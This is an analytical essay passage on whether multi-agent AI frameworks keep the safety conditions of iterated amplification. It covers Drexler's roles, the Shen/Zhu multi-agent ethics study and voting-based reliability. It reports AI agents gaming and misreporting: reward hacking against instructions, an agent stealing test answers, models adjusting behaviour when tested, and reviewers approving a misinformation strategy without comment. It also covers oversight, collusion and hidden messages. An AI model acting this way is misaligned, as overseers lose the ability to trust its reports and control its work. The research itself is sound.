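He guessed that if better agents sped up AI progress by one day now, they would slow it by half a day later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He thought a day gained later, when there would be powerful systems to study, was worth about two days now, so the gain would cancel the loss (0.5 × 2 = 1). But he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days for the later slowdown, which give results from a net loss of one day to a net gain of 0.8 days.

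The safety arguments moved his tentative guess towards a benefit. He still said he would hesitate to speed agents up deliberately, and he strongly discouraged anyone from doing it as safety work, since other researchers were already looking for the same improvements. He also acknowledged that agents might bring new risks as large as the existing ones.

### Goals stored as readable text

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that agents are easier to align if a program stores their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary text. Their main example was Smallville, a simulated town of such agents. One resident, Sam Moore, started with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading the neighbours. Someone who had read Sam's file could have predicted this, much as we predict what people will do from what they want and believe.

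They contrasted this with agents that learn their goals from rewards. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over instead. In another experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. When the researchers moved it somewhere with plenty of keys and few chests, it pursued the keys as well as the chests. A language model, by contrast, can interpret "put the red brick on the blue one" and infer that a spare key is no use without a chest.

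Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrated how much safer this might be by adjusting an earlier estimate by Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith's figures gave a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, assuming that people build AI with general human-level ability:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The factors are roughly the chances that safe systems are hard to build, that unsafe ones seek power in damaging ways, that people fail to stop them, and that the result is a catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divided the first and third by ten and the second by two, which lowered the total to about 0.05%. With smaller reductions they got 1.9%. The 200-fold improvement is the product of the assumed reductions, 10 × 2 × 10. They had no measurements to support those reductions, so the calculation only works out what their view would imply if it were right.

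Their argument relies on a human-given goal and a good base model, one that understands the written goal and actually pursues it. They thought a model would have trouble secretly pursuing another goal, since nobody tells it that its outputs control an agent and it would have to store any long-term plan in files that people can read. The first reason now looks weak, because a Claude Code subagent gets tools and instructions for using them, which make its situation fairly obvious. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can recognise when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

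As extra protection, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested letting an agent act only if, say, ten copies of the model recommend the same plan. This resembles Christiano's reliability amplification. They said much less about security. In response to evidence that a biased prompt can distort a model's reasoning, they said that agents would not receive biased prompts. But an agent that browses the web reads text by people who may want to influence it. One commenter asked why they hadn't discussed the attacks on the base model that had worried Christiano. His proposed defences required substantial resources.

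### Drexler's roles

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, made an argument that depends less on the model being well behaved. *Role Architectures* (Drexler, 2023) argues that people can use a model for important work even if it occasionally makes serious mistakes, provided they organise the work so that no single mistake does much harm.

In Drexler's design, some models propose plans, others criticise them, and a person chooses. Agents with limited tasks then carry out the plan in small steps, which people can review and revise. For the clinic, several models might propose ways to negotiate the lease and others might look for flaws. The manager would pick a plan, and an agent would have a week to carry it out without exceeding a maximum rent. By default, each task starts with the same fixed model and no memory of earlier tasks. Narrow roles also limit what can go wrong, because a model in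 one role sees a much smaller range of inputs than a public chatbot, which has to handle anything its users type.

This account depends mostly on sound combination. It depends less on the base model and the reliability of each call, and narrow roles help somewhat with security. Humans control the goal more firmly than in the other two accounts because a person picks the plan. But if the manager can't tell which plan is better, even after reading the AI critics' assessments, picking one provides little control. Amplification was meant to solve this problem, and Drexler's answer depends on the critics being able to explain the differences well enough.

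### Where the three accounts differ

| | Christiano | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Drexler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of safety | Weaker models taking steps that people understand | Goals and plans stored as text | Separate roles, limited tasks and human choice |
| How capable the models should be | As weak as the job allows | Ideally no stronger than GPT-4, with better memory and tools around it | As capable as anyone likes |
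| What people need to be able to read | The steps and the messages between them | The agent's goals, beliefs and plans | The proposed plans |
| Who judges a plan | Mostly the model, by guessing what people would approve | The model, perhaps with a second model grading it | A person, with advice from models |

Christiano and Drexler would disagree about a system in which one extremely capable model fills every role. In Christiano's view, it would lose the advantage of using weaker models. Drexler explicitly allows it in a companion essay, because work can be divided among roles without dividing up the abilities of the model that fills them.

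They would also disagree about agents that exchange strings of numbers instead of sentences. Switching to numbers would remove most of what makes agents safe on Christiano's account, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's agents need readable files by definition. When a commenter warned Drexler that models would learn to hide information in ordinary language, he agreed that readable wording was no guarantee. He thought it unwise to rely on understanding the messages between models, and cared more that people could understand the proposals the models produced.

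### Predictions to check

Christiano wrongly predicted that agents could become as useful as people before "any serious form of reward hacking" appeared. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), models sometimes cheat in ways their instructions forbid, even while mentioning those instructions in their reasoning.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, had doubted this view in 2023. He pointed out that AutoGPT didn't really work, and expected developers to get better agents through end-to-end training in complicated environments, which would make the agents hard to audit. Christiano guessed that such training would make at most a marginal difference to performance. He also gave a 50% chance that dividing a task among model calls that each see only part of the context would obviously help, by about as much as letting a model reason in writing. He expected models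 trained on results to keep breaking tasks into pieces that people could understand, at least superficially.

Habryka was right about the training. *System 2 Alignment* (Herd, 2025) describes "dramatic improvements" in OpenAI's o1 and o3 models after the company used reinforcement learning on their written reasoning. Christiano did better on dividing the context, at least for long inputs, where Recursive Language Models sometimes gained a great deal from it. Today's agents also still divide tasks in plain language. But the qualifier "superficially" matters, because a readable list of steps may leave out the real reason for them.

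One could test this view using Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's expectation that the pros and cons GPT-4 gives for a plan would predict how the plan would change in other circumstances. If an agent says it recommends a lease because it is easy to cancel, one can change the cancellation clause and see whether the recommendation changes.

Drexler's claim that structure matters has some experimental support. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) ran an automated search over ways of arranging agents. When the search optimised for both safety and ability, scores on safety tests rose by 79.4% on average, with no loss of ability. With other objectives, the search could produce arrangements that lowered safety scores. So dividing work among agents isn't enough to make a system safer, and a developer who looks only for better performance may choose an arrangement that makes it less safe.

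### Who still defends the view

Drexler holds that agent frameworks inherited the safety benefits. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) argues that the spread of these frameworks confirms a forecast he made in 2019, and that they give people new ways to intervene, such as limiting what the lead model knows. It also predicts that numerical messages between models will replace text. A later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, acknowledges that reward hacking is a real risk but considers it an engineering and governance problem.

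The biggest difficulty for Drexler's argument is that the models might collude against the people using them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) argues that designers can prevent this by using many different models, restricting communication between them and assigning some to find fault with others. Collusion is easier among a few similar models that can communicate freely, which is a problem for existing frameworks because a lead agent and its subagents usually come from the same company and may be copies of the same model.

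Seth Herd defends a narrower version of this view. Herd expects developers to have agents review important actions before taking them, to avoid expensive mistakes, and thinks the same reviews could also check whether an agent is keeping to its goals. A fresh copy of the model could do the review, so the review might work even if the agent's written reasoning is misleading. Herd originally imagined programmers writing these checks into the framework, and admits this is out of date now that developers train models to reason.

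Christiano sounds much more worried than he did in 2023. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that he warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He could still believe that agents made of weaker models are safer than one larger model of the same ability, but that would now offer little reassurance.

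Séb Krier, an AI governance specialist, gives the most direct recent defence of this view in *of swarms and sand gods* (2026). Krier's example is an agent that breaks into a website to steal the answers to a test. In a system divided into parts, a separate checker could reject any answer unless the log shows that the agent worked it out in the intended way. Developers can add such a checker quickly, whereas correcting the model may take another training run. Krier concedes that these checks won't catch every subtle form of cheating and that the models still need to be aligned.

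Krier also criticizes existing coding tools, in which the lead agent "is just trusted to delegate everything downstream in a fairly naive way". This is a little unfair to Claude Code, which in auto mode has a classifier review what subagents do. But a classifier that reviews actions doesn't necessarily check whether the lead agent divided the task sensibly or passed on what the user wanted.

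## The view that the safety conditions were left behind

At least one reader noticed a gap in 2023. This commenter asked Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini about attacks on the base model, and one of them replied that "info security" was important but that its value didn't depend on the kind of agent. That answered a different question. Information security protects computers and data from intruders, while Christiano used "security" to mean that it should be hard to find an input that makes a model behave badly. The exchange is an example of the jingle fallacy.

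Another forum commenter had found only one passing reference to security amplification or meta-execution on LessWrong in three years, and asked why people hardly ever mentioned them any more. Christiano's essay on security amplification appeared there in February 2019, so the comment probably dates from 2022 or later. Someone replied that both methods sounded like building "a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents", and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

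A search for two phrases can miss work that continues under other names. Researchers also had a good reason to stop discussing meta-execution, because Christiano had added a note to his essay saying that it couldn't work on its own. But the problem it was meant to solve remained. If the view is right, most of the seven conditions were left behind in a similar way, as developers kept dividing work but stopped asking what would make that safe.

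### The seven conditions in today's frameworks

In this table, "dropped" means the risk still exists and frameworks have no standard requirement that addresses it. "Replaced" means developers address the risk in another way, which may or may not be good enough.

| Condition | What the theory required | What agent frameworks do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good base | A single call behaves acceptably on questions small enough for a person to judge | Call a general-purpose model that its developer has already trained, often on large tasks | Replaced by the developer's own training and tests |
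| Sound combination | The team behaves as acceptably as its members | Let a lead model write the instructions, with optional reviewers | Mostly dropped |
| Faithful distillation | The trained model copies the team's good behaviour, and the overseer understands what it did | Usually leave the model unchanged, and have other model calls check the work | Copying never applied; model checkers replaced the informed overseer |
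| Human-given goal | The model learns the goal from how a person splits questions and weighs answers | Take a written request, which the model interprets | Replaced, though training on results can undermine it |
| Reliability | Failures don't compound as calls multiply | Offer retries, votes and cross-checks | Partly kept, as an option |
| Security | Harmful inputs get harder to find as the system grows | Restrict tools, ask for permission and screen actions | Replaced by more conventional protections |
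| Divisibility | People can split hard questions into easier ones | Divide a task when it seems useful | Never applied, since a model can do the task whole |

Developers of agent frameworks never claimed that their systems were safe by induction, so they haven't broken a promise by ignoring a condition of Christiano's argument. Ignoring a condition matters only if the risk behind it exists in their systems. For the first three conditions, there is now some evidence on whether it does.

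### Can each call be trusted?

Christiano's scheme starts with questions small enough for a person to tell whether the answer is acceptable. Agent frameworks use a model that can already do far more than answer such questions, and they rely on its developer having trained it to behave well.

This works better than one might have guessed in 2018. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a fictional bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% in 18 months. The bank mentions that poorer households and some minority communities are especially profitable because they often extend their loans, refinance or pay late fees. In the published example, a single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 refused to help the bank target vulnerable people and proposed clearer fees and help for customers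 in financial difficulty. A grader model gave this response seven out of seven for ethics and two out of seven for business value.

The researchers also tried telling agents to ignore ethics. In the business tasks, single agents then refused more often than when they simply received the bank's kind of request. In a task about treating hospital patients for sepsis, they consistently refused to discharge people in life-threatening ways, even with explicit permission to act unethically. But in a task about recommending news articles, the same instruction could steer them towards promoting misinformation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in the business tasks without any such instruction. (The grader used Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which OpenAI's models never trained on, but a second grader based on OpenAI's own principles gave a similar picture.)

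So the quality of the base depends on the model and the task. Tests like these also cover only the situations that testers think of, and Christiano has warned that models can recognise when someone is testing them. A person who judges small questions knows what a good answer looks like, but nobody can judge a week of an agent's work in the same way.

A call can also behave well on its own piece of a harmful task. Shen, Zhu and colleagues mention two earlier studies of this. Erik Jones and two co-authors showed that an attacker can misuse a combination of safe models by dividing up a task, and Devansh Srivastav and Xiao Zhang found that splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts makes an attack more likely to succeed. The call that carries out one action may never be given the larger plan. This complicates the view of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who expected advanced models to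 be safer inside an agent because each action would belong to a plan that others could evaluate.

### Does a team of well-behaved calls behave well?

Shen, Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, ran the most direct test of sound combination so far. They gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running the same model. In each task, a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour.

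Ten of the tasks were consultancy projects like the bank's, based on cases in which US federal agencies had punished companies. Managers, specialists and interns, all played by the model, exchanged emails until one of them wrote a proposal. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the same roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them. The other two tasks, on sepsis and news, involved writing software. A project manager divided the work among programmers, who had to approve each other's code. The researchers built these teams with the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for making agents.

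With Opus 4.1, the consultancy teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business goals and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. For the bank, one team proposed looking for customers in postcodes where households earned less than $45,000 and offering loans designed around refinancing. Some of the team's agents had raised ethical concerns, and the team responded by adding a plan to document business reasons for everything, for use in "regulatory defense". The proposal scored 5.5 out of 7 for business value and 2.5 for ethics.

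Some of this gap exists because single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap shrank only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. The researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, a somewhat smaller gap than in the model grader's scores (0.85 and 0.42).

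#### How the ethics got lost

From reading the transcripts, the researchers suggest two main causes. One was how managers divided the work. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did those jobs without considering the wider purpose. Anything the manager left out of an instruction tended to be missing from the work. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for unverified sources. In 37 of 50 runs, teams used a language model alone, with no explicit safeguards.

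The other cause was that agents with concerns couldn't get the rest of the team to act on them. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored these agents' emails and then stopped writing to them. In a news team, one programmer wrote a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another to approve it. The second had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

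This is very close to Zhu's 2018 YouTube example, in which the purpose of a task is lost during delegation. Shen, Zhu and colleagues conclude more generally that "alignment does not compose by default".

#### A newer model narrowed the gap on some tasks

The researchers repeated the tests with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The numbers below are the average differences between teams and single agents, so a negative number for ethics means teams did worse.

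| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the ethics gap between single agents and teams almost closed, but the teams' advantage on business goals almost disappeared too. That isn't too surprising, because the researchers chose tasks in which unethical choices help meet those goals, so a team that stops making such choices loses much of its apparent effectiveness. In the news task, Opus 4.5 improved the ethics of single agents and teams by the same amount, so the gap remained.

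The averages also hide some bad cases. With Opus 4.5, teams still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores when the client wanted to open a car plant or influence opinion before an election. These cases matter more than the average for a safety argument about rare disasters.

Results for other companies' models are largely inconclusive. GPT-4.1 showed little consistent gap between single agents and teams, but its single agents already had low scores, so its teams had less room to score lower. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, and its teams were worse at the job, which makes their ethics hard to compare.

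The researchers sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and others with none, and the gap didn't depend strongly on the structure. Rosser and Foerster did find arrangements that improved safety scores a lot, but they used an automated search designed to find them. Developers who choose a structure for speed or convenience probably won't find a safe one by accident.

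These results come from tasks built to create a conflict, so they don't measure how often ordinary delegation goes wrong. They also don't show that amplification would have failed. In Christiano's design, a person splits the question and weighs the answers, and a person would be more likely to object to a plan for trapping poor customers in debt. But each copy of that person further down the tree sees only one sub-question and could make the same mistake as the agent doing financial projections.

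#### Ordinary failures of coordination

Teams of agents also fail when there is no ethical conflict. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues had six experts study seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks. On common benchmarks, these systems were often barely better than a single agent. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Misalignment here means that agents fail to coordinate, not that they have bad values. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which argues that autonomous systems need human judgment at certain points, gives the size of the study's collection as 1,642 recorded runs.

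The models in that research are from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, so any failure rates are probably out of date. The kinds of failure still turn up, though. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which agents worked together on probability estimates:

- Agents who criticised each other's views talked a minority out of the correct answer.
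- Agents who worked in sequence produced a confident estimate, because the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.
- Agents who were supposed to reach agreement settled near the midpoint of their views.

In each case the structure of the team shaped the mistake, and the paper argues that one could predict the likely type of failure from a team's design. That would help developers, but three cases are limited evidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a larger study, classifies failures so that developers can catch them early. It examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same miscommunication happens in runs that succeed.

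Safety researchers have also studied these problems. A 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Lewis Hammond and others covers coordination failures, conflict and collusion between AI systems. Shen, Zhu and colleagues cite it to support the claim that researchers need to understand how aligned models interact.

### Does anyone who understands the work oversee it?

Christiano's plan depends on informed oversight. In an agent framework, the overseer is usually either a lead agent that has read a summary or a reviewer that is another call to the same model.

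Such reviewers often do very little. In the software teams that Shen, Zhu and colleagues studied, they usually ran existing tests and approved the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. The researchers worry that this creates an appearance of oversight and may even make the other agents less careful, since each can assume that another agent is handling ethics. They report that simple review-based fixes did not close the gap. Cemri and colleagues also found superficial checking. In one example, a chess program passed because it compiled, although it didn't apply the rules of chess properly.

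Reviewers with written criteria and access to the original files might solve part of this, since they are better placed than reviewers that rerun old tests. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that checking each part cannot replace checking the whole, because accidents can come from interactions among parts that all work as designed. In the bank example, a reviewer could confirm that the income figures were right, the marketing plan was feasible and the documents were in order, and still approve a plan to exploit poor borrowers. Somebody who is able to act also has to hear about the consequences.

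People can read the transcripts, but this takes time. Suppose the chain of clinics uses one subagent for each of its 100 leases. A manager who spent ten minutes on each transcript would need almost 17 hours, and would still have to decide whether the subagents had understood the contracts. Amplification was supposed to give the overseer assistants for this work. A developer could use existing parts to build something similar today, with agents that inspect the transcripts and answer the manager's questions about them, but somebody would have to decide that the manager's understanding is worth paying for.

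The lack of an informed overseer is less dangerous in an agent framework than it would have been in Christiano's scheme. In his scheme, the overseer's judgments train the next model, so approving bad work teaches it to do more of the same. In a framework that leaves its model unchanged, a careless reviewer lets through one bad answer. This protection disappears if the developer later trains a model on the approved results.

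Many businesses notice the lack of proper oversight without having heard of amplification. An opinion article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes the guardrails in agent frameworks as piecemeal additions and reports that technology executives don't trust agents with their data. It says earlier technologies followed the same pattern, such as cloud computing, which companies adopted before they developed ways to secure it. If agent frameworks are following this pattern, the missing safety conditions are a normal delay. But engineers would still be rediscovering the safeguards through their own accidents, even though some of the problems had been described in print since 2018.

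### Did the problems move to scalable oversight?

People who doubt that anything was lost can point out that Christiano's problems have their own research field, scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI on tasks they couldn't judge unaided. Iterated amplification is one proposal in that field, and a 2023 survey of alignment research still listed it alongside factored cognition. On this account, agent developers don't discuss the conditions because other people are working on them, much as most engineers who use encryption don't study number theory.

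The best-known alternative to amplification is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a person who couldn't have found the answer alone decides which was more convincing. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and others, 2024) provides experimental support for this. Judges answered questions about stories they weren't allowed to read. Each question had two possible answers, and two models that had read the story argued over which was right. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. Language model judges improved from 48% to 76%.

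A lead agent is in much the same position as those judges, because it has to make decisions about files that only its subagents have read, so the results could be useful to people who build frameworks. For a lease, the lead agent could have two subagents read the contract and quote its clauses, one arguing that the clinic can safely sign and the other that it can't. The cross-checking in Claude Code's research workflow partly resembles this, but its agents check claims rather than argue the other side, and Anthropic explains the feature as a way to get more accurate results.

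The reply is therefore fairly convincing for informed oversight, where research has clearly continued. It is less convincing for sound combination. Debate helps a judge choose between two answers, but doesn't prevent a manager from leaving an ethical constraint out of an instruction.

#### Whether the research reaches developers

None of the 59 entries in the reference list of the paper by Shen, Zhu and colleagues is about iterated amplification, factored cognition or debate as a form of oversight. Such entries would be about as likely here as anywhere, since the paper is safety research, mostly by Anthropic staff, on whether good behaviour survives when work is divided. The closest to these topics is Anthropic's 2022 paper on constitutional AI, in which a model helps to judge outputs against written principles. The list also includes Cemri and colleagues' study, the report by Hammond and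 others, two works on why human organisations fail, and Anthropic's account of its research system.

The list does include a 2023 paper on "multiagent debate" by Yilun Du and others, but this is another case of two different things sharing a name. In Du's method, several copies of a model compare answers over a few rounds until they agree, which makes the answers more accurate. No person judges the debate, and the method works even when none of the copies is lying.

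The researchers may have read the older work without citing it, but they explain their findings with ideas from economics and social psychology, and they reach Zhu's conclusion without using Zhu's argument. If research on scalable oversight had continued to address the problem of sound combination, one would expect to see it discussed here.

Product design gives a similar impression. Claude Code's built-in subagents for exploring and planning start without the project's standing instructions. There may be practical reasons for this, but Shen, Zhu and colleagues blame this kind of omission for much of the gap they report. They think the way a team divides and coordinates its work has to be designed to preserve constraints on the whole task. A framework could do that by automatically attaching those constraints to every delegation, though this would use some extra tokens.

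Safety work also reaches agents through model training. Opus 4.5 closed most of the gap in two of the three settings without any change to how the teams worked, so everyone who switched to it benefited. In the news task, however, it still behaved worse in a team than alone. That is a reason for framework developers not to leave safety to the companies that train the models, even though the gains in the other settings make that tempting.

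## Do errors grow or shrink when many calls are combined?

Agent frameworks have come closer to keeping amplification's reliability condition than any of its others. A developer can have several calls attempt the same step and compare the results. Christiano explained in 2016 why amplification would need something like this, and in 2025 a research team used voting to complete more than a million steps without a mistake. Voting works well against random errors but does much less about errors that every copy of a model makes.

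### How failures add up

Suppose a team answers a question in ten steps, each step goes wrong 1% of the time, and one bad step ruins the answer. All ten steps go well with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the team fails about 10% of the time. If ten such teams work on the parts of a larger question, a hundred steps have to go well, and the failure rate is 63%. With a thousand steps it is 99.996%. A lower error rate per step only delays this. If each call fails once in a million times and every round of amplification multiplies the number of calls by ten, failure is more likely than success after six rounds.

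To describe a failure worse than a wrong answer, Christiano imagined many copies of himself working together. Each makes an honest effort, but on one day in a million a copy might feel an urge to see the world destroyed. The aim of reliability amplification is a group that would want this on, say, only one day in a billion.

He defined the problem in terms of an agent drawn at random from a mixture. With probability 1 − ε the agent behaves acceptably on every input, and with probability ε it is an adversary that may do anything. Whether an agent is bad therefore depends on the draw, not on the question it gets.

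### Three agents and a vote

Christiano's remedy was to draw three agents instead of one. They discuss the decision, and each one proposes an action and votes for every proposal it approves of. The group takes the proposal with the most approvals and breaks ties at random.

At least two of the three agents are bad with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, which is about 0.03% when ε is 1%. Christiano accepted that the group would fail in those cases. Exactly one agent is bad with probability about 3ε. If the group then picked a proposal at random, it would choose the bad one a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would return to about ε. The scheme therefore depends on the two good agents recognising each other's proposals as good. If they always can, the error falls from ε to the order of ε². If they do only somewhat better than chance, it falls by a smaller factor, and the group can repeat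 the procedure to reduce it further.

A drop to the order of ε² outweighs the compounding if the agents start out fairly reliable. With ten steps per question and a vote on each step, the failure rate goes from ε to about 30ε², which is lower if ε is below about 3%. A rate of 1% falls to 0.3% after one round and 0.03% after the next, even though the questions get harder, but a rate of 5% rises to 7% after one round.

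Long tasks are harder because each agent may have its own plan. Suppose three agents are negotiating the clinic's lease. One plans to threaten to move out, and the group adopts its opening offer. If that agent later fails, the other two may not know how to continue. Christiano thought the agents would have to develop a shared plan that any of them could carry on with.

He also gave three warnings. The first was that majority voting relies on there being one right answer. Engineers use it to protect computers from faults, running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. But suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one of them, voting can't single out the bad answer, and the error rate stays at 1%.

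The agents also need roughly equal abilities. In a group of two people and a malicious superintelligence, the superintelligence would probably get its way.

And agents that spend time criticising each other's proposals have less time to think about their own, so voting makes the group less capable. Christiano wrote the resulting trade-off as a condition. Let splitting a question raise ability by Δ′ and multiply the failure rate by R′, and let a round of voting lower ability by Δ and divide the failure rate by R. Amplification can then improve both ability and reliability if

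Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

For example, splitting might add 10 points of ability and make failure 10 times as likely, while voting subtracts 4 points and makes failure 100 times less likely. Two rounds of splitting and one round of voting would then add 16 points of ability and leave the chance of failure unchanged. Christiano thought the condition was plausible but far from certain.

### A million steps without an error

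*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The player moves one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed, and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Models that wrote out the whole solution by themselves rarely got past five or six disks, and the shortest solution for six disks takes 63 moves.

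The researchers divided the work as finely as possible:

1. Each call makes one move. Its prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and it returns the next move and the new position.
2. The software collects independent answers until one has k more votes than any other.
3. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both are signs that the model got confused.

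If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

This is because every series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a counterpart in which each right vote is swapped for a wrong one and vice versa. The original series is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its counterpart, so those are the odds that the winner is right. When p is 0.99, the odds are 99 to 1 for a single vote and 99³ to 1 for a lead of three.

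| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Wrong moves expected in the whole puzzle | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single vote) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Increasing the required lead from three votes to four takes about a third more calls and raises the chance of a perfect run from 34% to 99%. Because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, a much longer task would need only slightly more votes per step.

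This is affordable only because the steps are so small. If each call made 1,000 moves, almost no answer would be entirely right, and by the paper's formula the same voting would cost about 23,000 times as much.

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, and required a lead of three. The formula gives a 99.9% chance of success at that error rate, and the system made every move correctly. The researchers acknowledge that a short program could also solve the puzzle, but they were testing whether model calls could be made reliable over a long series, and the run shows that they can for this kind of task.

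### What the method assumes

The puzzle avoids most of Christiano's difficulties. The voters never talk to each other, so a clever one can't sway the rest, and each uses its whole call to choose a move. But voting without discussion is only useful if correct answers match, which they do here because every position in the puzzle has one correct next move. Three good plans for negotiating a lease would probably count as three different answers with one vote each.

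If the agents discuss their answers, persuasion becomes a problem again. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) analyses multi-agent systems using the theory of error-correcting codes. It describes the million-step result as a good match for its principles, but excludes debate between models because messages in a debate can be persuasive and confident but wrong.

The researchers also supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove that any computable problem can be split among calls that each need only a small context. But proving that a split exists doesn't give a model a way to find it. They also treat each call as a fixed function, so there are no random errors to compound.

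Meyerson and colleagues took a first step towards automating the split. In a small experiment on multiplication, some calls proposed ways to divide the problem and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers correctly every time and six-digit numbers about 95% of the time. This is closer to Christiano's scheme, because the voting calls only have to judge proposals, not produce identical ones, though the paper doesn't cite him for it.

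The biggest difference is the cause of the errors. GPT-4.1 mini's mistakes were accidents. A bad agent in Christiano's sense could make a million correct moves and then deliberately make a wrong one when it would do the most damage. The vote would still stop it if the other voters were good, but in the puzzle all the voters were the same model, with the same prompt and nearly the same settings.

Christiano's calculation makes sense for copies of a person who occasionally has a terrible day, because when one copy has a bad day, the others probably don't. Copies of a trained model share the same weights, so if the model would do something harmful in a certain situation, most of its copies would probably vote for it. Meyerson and colleagues argue that running agents separately makes it harder for them to collude, but copies can make the same choice without communicating.

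Readers of Christiano's essay raised this problem at the time. One said that three identical agents can't be combined usefully. Another asked about questions on which an agent is very likely to fail, where a vote would make failure even more likely. Christiano answered that he defined a good agent as one that behaves acceptably on all inputs. He left inputs that make an agent fail to security amplification, so his voting scheme was never meant to work without it.

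### When every copy makes the same mistake

Even the successful run showed signs of shared errors. If mistakes had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. Before the researchers discarded suspicious answers, both votes were wrong much more often than that.

One step took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers the researchers published for it, the model read a peg upside down and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. Two of these answers made the same illegal move but listed the resulting position differently, so the software counted them as separate candidates. This split the wrong votes, which helped the right answer.

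In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the method on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue pieces have to swap places on a single row. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy, used one call per move and required a lead of three votes, but didn't discard suspicious answers.

| Pieces per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With voting and looking ahead |
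|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

A method that had completed a million moves in one puzzle failed within 195 moves in another. Most steps were easy for o4-mini, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, usually because it miscounted a long row of red pieces. Voting makes a wrong answer more likely on such steps. If a single call is right 40% of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes lowers the chance of a right answer to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to under 2%.

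Pushkin and Abbé got further by dividing the work less strictly. When the votes on a move disagreed, the model predicted eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and their system took a vote among those predictions. Moves that the model got wrong in isolation were often correct as part of a longer sequence. This method used nearly five times as many tokens as ordinary voting. The improvement suggests that very small steps have a drawback, since a call limited to one move is unlikely to detect an earlier mistake.

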